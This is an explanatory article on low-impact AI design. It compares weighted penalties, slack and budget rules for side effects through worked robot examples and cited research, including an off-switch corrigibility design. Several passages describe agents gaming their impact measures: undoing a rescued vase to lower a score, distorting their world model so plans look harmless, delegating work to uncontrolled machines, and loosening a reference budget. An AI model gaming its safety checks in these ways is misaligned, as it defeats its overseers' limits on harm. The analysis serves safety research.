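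For the box, an aspiration might be an average task value of at least 6 and average damage of at most 5. The robot can meet it by always taking the mat, or by tossing a coin to choose between the rug and the bare floor. If the robot discovers the glass door, the aspiration allows it to use the door but doesn't require it to. A robot that went through the door on 2% of runs, over the rug on 30% and along the bare floor on the rest would have an average task value of 6.32 and average damage of exactly 5. The aspiration limits only averages, so rare and severe harm has to be excluded in some other way.

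SatisfIA, a research project on agents of this kind, gives its reasons in *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*. Its researchers doubt that anyone can write down an objective that a very capable agent could safely maximise, so they work from the hypothesis that such an agent shouldn't maximise any function of the state of the world or its history. This hypothesis would also rule out minimising an impact measure once the task reaches K, since an agent that pushes a flawed measure to its minimum may do something extreme. The researchers describe the project as exploratory, with no clear conclusions yet.

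### When one number cannot express a preference

Everything so far concerns which plans a rule selects when the figures are known. Utility theory asks which preferences a single number can represent at all. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern gave four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
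- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, with the same probability, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some function gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues look for the corresponding conditions in reinforcement learning, under which maximising a single expected total reward can express any goal.

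Continuity is the condition that a strict safety priority breaks. Suppose the owner prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and either to a delivery in which the robot injures somebody. Continuity requires that, at some probability of injury, the owner is indifferent between a fast delivery with that risk and a slow, safe one. No such probability exists for an owner who would refuse any risk of injury, however small, in return for speed.

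In 1954 Hausner showed that, even without continuity, a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order can represent preferences that meet the other three conditions. The theorem doesn't determine how many numbers are needed.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, identifies a case where the answer is two. It assumes one outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than any lottery without it. Preferences among safe lotteries still meet all four conditions, and the person isn't indifferent between all safe outcomes. The paper proves that these preferences have a utility with two parts:

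- a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility
- the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0)

When the agent takes expectations, the first number becomes minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, so the agent compares options by this probability first and uses ordinary utility only to break ties.

Combining the value of a delivery and the harm of an injury into one number isn't enough to stop a robot from risking an injury to save time. If a fast delivery is worth 10, a slow one 4 and an injury −1,000,000, then a fast delivery with a one-in-a-million chance of injury is worth about 9, so the robot prefers it to the slow one. With a larger penalty, the robot would still accept a small enough chance of injury.

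In a sequence of decisions, the agent has to track both its chance of staying safe and its expected reward. Reward earned early in a run counts in proportion to the chance that the rest of the run is safe, because an unsafe run has utility (−1, 0) whatever the agent earned before.

The result is a strong argument against using a single reward when the owner has such preferences, but few people do. Anyone who drives to a shop accepts a tiny risk of injury for a small convenience. An agent with a strict safety priority would give up its task to lower the risk by one in a trillion, and in most real settings some action can lower it by that much. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that goals nobody is willing to trade off may be uncommon in practice.

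The paper also notes that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If the fast route has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury and the slow route has none, a penalty of 6,000 is enough to make the robot choose the slow route. The same penalty would be too small in a building where the fast route's chance of injury is one in a million.

Budgets depart further from the classical conditions than a strict order does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* points out that constrained MDPs violate independence as well as continuity, and the box shows how. With a cap of 5 on average damage, always taking the mat is acceptable and always crossing the rug isn't, so the mat is better. Now suppose that under both plans the robot uses the bare floor on half of its runs.

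| Other half of the runs | Average task value | Average damage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rug route | 7 | 5 |
| Mat route | 5 | 2.5 |

Both mixtures are within the cap, and the one with the rug has the higher task value, so adding the same clean runs to both options has reversed their order. Slack can have the same effect. With a slack of 4, the mat ranks above the bare floor because the bare floor's task value is too low. But suppose the robot crosses the rug on half of its runs. Using the bare floor on the other half then gives an average task value of 7, which is acceptable, and does less damage than using the mat.

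Because of these reversals, an agent with a limit on averages can't judge a choice without knowing what it does on its other runs.

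## What each rule leaves to the designer

The designer has to set a number for each of the three rules (a weight, a slack or a budget) before the rule can choose a plan. The meaning of that number depends on the units of the task reward, the impact measure or both.

### Changing the units

Suppose the box robot can run with a weight of 2, a slack of 4 or a budget of 5. One software update divides every damage figure by 10. Another update measures time in seconds instead of steps, with five seconds per step, and rescales the delivery reward to match, so the three routes are worth 50, 30 and 20.

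| | λ = 2 | δ = 4 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Bare floor | Mat | Mat |
| Damage divided by 10 | Rug | Mat | Rug |
| Task values multiplied by 5 | Rug | Rug | Mat |

If a robot picks a single plan, the slack rule uses damage figures only to rank plans, and the budget rule uses task values only to rank plans. Rescaling those numbers preserves the rankings, so the robot's choice stays the same. A weighted penalty combines amounts on both scales, so rescaling either one can change the choice even when the plans' effects are the same.

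To set a slack, the designer has to understand only the units that measure task performance. Setting a budget requires understanding only the units that measure damage, and setting a weight requires understanding both.

If policies can be randomised, the designer must decide how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which is worse. Under a slack of 4, the mixture of rug and bare floor beat the mat when a severe stain scored 10, with an average of 3.33 units of damage. If the owner raises that score to 20, the mixture averages 6.67 units and the mat becomes the better choice.

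Setting the slack as a percentage of V\* removes the effect of the time unit but makes the size of the delivery reward matter. A slack of 40% allows the mat whether the robot counts steps or seconds. But if the delivery reward rises from 20 to 40, V\* becomes 30 and the slack becomes 12, so the robot switches to the bare floor. Setting the slack as a percentage of the steps taken avoids this problem.

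Impact is often harder to interpret than delay. An owner can picture a four-step delay, but few people could say whether an average reachability loss of 0.03 means a broken vase or a blocked corridor. A designer can also change the scale by accident. If they add states to the model that the agent's actions don't make harder to reach, the average loss falls and a fixed budget permits more damage.

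### Harms the measure leaves out

Lindner and colleagues describe software that runs a chemical plant and can choose among many reactions. The software's impact measure is the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't running, so a tonne of oxygen counts the same as a tonne of poison. They argue that tuning the weight on the impact penalty doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or risks releasing toxic waste.

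Slack, budgets and weighted penalties do not help if side effects are measured in tonnes released, regardless of harm. Suppose reaction A has a task value of 10 and releases 8 tonnes of oxygen, while reaction B has a task value of 9 and releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste. The software chooses B with a slack of 1, a budget of 5 tonnes or a weight of 0.5 per tonne. If it had ignored side effects, it would have chosen A and harmed nobody.

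A measure that counts every change also discourages good side effects. If the plant's software found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the measure would penalize that. Designers can score changes by how much people value them, but then they have to specify those values for every situation, which impact measures were supposed to avoid.

### Badly chosen baselines

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. A low impact score therefore means only that the world is close to the baseline.

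Doing nothing is an unsafe baseline for a car on a highway. Steering round a bend would count as a large impact and letting go of the wheel would count as none, so a budget of zero would force the car to let go. A slack works better if most of the task reward comes from arriving, because a crash would lose more reward than the slack allows. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe baseline policy, but they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

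Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as an impact. After collecting the reward, the robot can put the vase back on the belt to reduce its impact score.

If the robot loses no reward by putting the vase back, it will put it back under any slack, even zero, and under any positive penalty weight. Under a budget, it has a reason to do so only if saving the vase would otherwise exceed the cap.

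Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a robot opens the front door on its way to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless somebody closes the door. The measure penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish consequences of the task, such as the saved vase, from steps towards completing it, such as the open door. The agent should leave the consequences alone but may undo the steps. For a task with a clear goal, a causal model could identify which is which. Lindner and colleagues leave other tasks as an open problem.

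### Late and unpredictable effects

Some harm appears long after the action that caused it, so the measure has to simulate the future. The simulation often assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action, which makes some safe actions look dangerous. For example, a simulated robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing.

The simulation also has to run long enough to include delayed damage. Suppose it covers a week, and a 12-step route damages a pipe that floods the room after a month. The measured damage is zero and the task value is 8, so the robot chooses this route over a cleaner one whether it has a weight of 2, a slack of 4 or a budget of 5.

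A longer simulation includes more effects that nobody cares about or can predict. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can change the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. They also discuss an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, that shift would count as a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth.

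Suppose such effects add 1,000 units to the measured damage of every delivery route. With a budget of 5 or a weight of 2, the robot leaves the box where it is. Lowering the weight doesn't help, because any weight low enough for the robot to deliver the box also makes it cross the rug. With a slack of 4, the robot still takes the mat, because the extra 1,000 units don't change the ranking of the routes. If the extra amount varied from route to route, it could easily outweigh the difference between a clean floor and a ruined rug.

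The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, instead of two exact courses of events. This would average out disturbances that the agent didn't cause, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working implementation.

### Lower scores without less harm

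The agent calculates the baseline and its impact with its own model of the world. It therefore has an incentive to change the model so that its plans appear harmless. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a false impression of low impact also helps the agent pursue its goals in the real world.

An agent might also build a second machine or persuade a person to do the work. If the agent doesn't control the machine, attainable utility preservation may miss that machine's abilities, because it measures only what the agent itself can achieve. Measures based on features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, don't have this gap, because they count changes no matter who or what causes them.

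Under the slack rule, the agent always prefers a lower impact score, so it has a reason to exploit any such loophole. A budget gives the agent no such reason if its preferred plan is already within the cap. But if the cap blocks a very valuable plan, the agent has a lot to gain from making that plan look harmless.

### Margins for error

Even with a sound measure, the agent's estimates can be wrong. Suppose each estimate of task value may be off by up to e. A plan passes the slack test if

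estimated V(π) ≥ estimated V\* − δ

The plan's true value may be e lower than estimated and the true V\* e higher, so the true loss can reach δ + 2e. To keep the loss within δ, the designer has to set the slack at δ − 2e.

Suppose the slack is 4 and each estimate can be off by up to 1. If the robot estimates the rug route at 9 when its true value is 10, and the bare-floor route at 5 when its true value is 4, the apparent loss is 4, so it takes the bare floor and actually loses 6. A slack of 2 would prevent this, but it would also exclude the mat when the estimates are correct.

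A budget needs a smaller margin because it compares an estimate with a fixed number. If damage estimates can be off by up to e, a cap of B − e keeps the true damage within B. With B = 5 and e = 1, the working cap is 4, which excludes the mat when the robot estimates its damage correctly. To keep the mat available whatever the error, the owner would have to raise the working cap to 6, which would let the true damage reach 7.

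Under a weighted penalty, errors in estimating task value and damage both affect the score. If task values may be off by up to e_V and damage by up to e_C, the chosen plan's true score can be as much as 2(e_V + λe_C) below the best. The bound on damage rises by that amount divided by λ. With λ = 2 and both errors at 1, the bound rises from 5 to 8.

The margin has to cover the largest error among all the plans the agent considers, because the agent tends to choose plans whose damage it has underestimated. Suppose 1,000 fast plans each do 6 units of damage, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. About 160 of those plans will appear to meet a cap of 5.

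Naiff and Goel argue that overestimating impact is the safer mistake, since it makes the agent more cautious than necessary. This is true of a budget, because a plan that meets the cap on an overestimate also meets it in reality, but it isn't always true of a slack. If the robot overestimates the mat's damage at 12, it will cross the rug instead, which does 10.

The meaning of a score can also change as the agent's model improves. If a better camera detects worn fibres as well as stains, the mat's score might rise from 5 to 50 and the rug's from 10 to 100. With a slack of 4, the agent still chooses the mat, but a budget of 5 now rules it out, so someone has to review the budget after each update.

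### Who sets the number

Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that the right balance depends on how much harm users will tolerate, so finding it requires their feedback. A designer setting a slack would naturally ask whoever is waiting for the task. A designer setting an impact budget should also ask the people who would suffer the damage. For example, the owner of a self-driving car can decide how much delay is acceptable, but pedestrians should have a say in how much the car may splash them.

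People may disagree about how bad a side effect is, so Naiff and Goel suggest scoring each action by the highest impact that anyone assigns to it. A cap of 5 on the total score then limits the damage to 5 by each person's own measure. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more readily about the size of a change than about whether it is good. But in a large group, somebody will object strongly to almost any action, so the cap may rule out every useful plan.

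An owner can use delivery records and the cost of past delays to help choose a slack, and cleaning bills and complaints to help set a budget. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing the agent in environments that increasingly resemble the real one. For a trading system, this would include historical data and deliberately extreme inputs. They also suggest that the agent ask the designer for guidance when its impact score is high. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the weight after each observed outcome to keep the long-run rate of violations at or below a target set by the user, but this works only if somebody can recognise a violation.

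### Counting impact in paperclips

An early version of attainable utility preservation, from 2018, offered a way to make the budget easier to interpret. The designer gives the agent a device that makes one paperclip. The agent estimates the impact of using it, u, with the same measure it applies to everything else, and the designer allows N such units. Task utility runs from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises

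task utility − impact / (N × u)

A plan with more than N units of impact incurs a penalty above 1. The task is worth at most 1, so the agent prefers doing nothing to carrying out such a plan. This rule is a weighted penalty with its damage bound set at N paperclips.

The method solves the rescaling problem for impact. If an update multiplies every impact score by 10, u also rises tenfold and the agent's choice stays the same. The owner of the box could measure impact in footprints on the mat. If a footprint scores 0.5, a budget of ten footprints allows 5 units of damage, and it would still allow the damage to the mat after an update that divided every score by 10.

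An agent could loosen its budget by increasing the impact of the reference action. To prevent this, the design blocks any action the agent expects to raise u and uses the smallest nonzero value of u calculated so far.

The designer still has to choose N, and raising it until the agent becomes useful carries the same risk as lowering a weight. Using a reference unit also doesn't correct errors in the impact measure. At the chemical plant, the waste allowed by a budget of ten paperclips' worth could still be poisonous.

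### Ranking low impact above the task

A designer could try to avoid choosing an exchange rate by ranking low impact strictly above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this in a design for agents that let people correct them or shut them down. The agent's priorities, from highest to lowest, are to defer to a person, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, keep its impact low and do its task. The design measures impact on a scale from 0 to 1, using a version of attainable utility preservation that allows for an agent that can't observe everything.

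The setting is an off-switch game. The agent can act at once, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the agent off.

The design expresses the ranking as a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. For impact and the task, the condition is

α₄ > (2B / c) × α₅

where α₄ is the weight on impact, α₅ is the weight on the task, task utility lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest impact above zero. Switching from an option with some impact to one with none gains at least cα₄ and loses at most 2Bα₅, so the agent always gains by switching.

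If B is 10 and c is 0.01, impact needs more than 2,000 times the weight of the task. If impacts could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would be enough, so the proof assumes that impact takes only finitely many values. The designer doesn't have to decide how to trade one goal against the other but still has to know the largest possible task utility and the smallest possible impact.

The proof also assumes that an option with zero impact is always available. By that stage, the agent has already chosen to wait for approval, so it reduces impact only by choosing a different truthful message. For the box robot with the bare floor blocked, leaving the box where it is would be the only option with zero impact.

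Nayebi also allows for errors in learning and planning. The probability that the agent has any impact is at most

(planning error + 4 × largest error in the total score) / (cα₄ − 2Bα₅)

Raising α₄ increases the bound's denominator, but it also magnifies any error in the learned impact measure. If that error can reach e, the bound stays above 4e/c however large α₄ is. For a bound of 5% with c = 0.01, the agent would have to estimate impact to within about 0.0001.

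The guarantee for several rounds is even more restrictive, since it requires a discount factor below c/(2 + c), or about 0.005 in this example. The next round must therefore count for less than about half a percent as much as the current one. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards for agents that look further ahead, but doesn't work through the proof for that case. The abstract of the November 2025 revision presents the work as a solution for Nayebi's off-switch setting, which is more accurate than a general claim about deployed agents would be.

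*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also supports strict priorities for moral requirements. It acknowledges that these priorities are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, and says that other systems must be able to bring the agent to a safe state in such cases.

### Guarantees and remaining choices

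The table covers the three rules, with separate rows for the main versions of slack and budget. "Damage" means damage as calculated by the impact measure, so every guarantee also depends on that measure and its baseline, both of which the designer has to supply.

| Rule | Guarantee | Conditions | Left to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Average damage is at most (V\* − V₀)/λ, and average task loss is at most λ times the damage avoided | The agent finds the best policy for the penalised reward; inaction has zero impact | The exchange rate between task value and damage |
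| Slack for the whole run | Average task loss is at most δ, with the least damage possible within that limit; damage itself has no cap | The agent knows V\* and finds the best policy within the slack | The acceptable task loss, and whether an average is good enough |
| Slack for each choice | Expected task loss from any state is at most δ; damage has no cap and may be far above the minimum | Future rewards are discounted; η = (1 − γ)δ; task values are accurate | The acceptable task loss, and whether such small local losses are useful |
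| Budget for the average | Average damage is at most B, with the best task value possible within that limit; task loss has no cap | Some policy meets the budget; damage estimates are accurate | The acceptable damage, the period it covers and what to do if no policy fits |
| Budget for every run | Damage never exceeds B in a run; task loss has no cap | The agent tracks the remaining budget and knows the worst outcome of each action; some policy always fits | The same choices as for an average budget, and how finely to measure damage |
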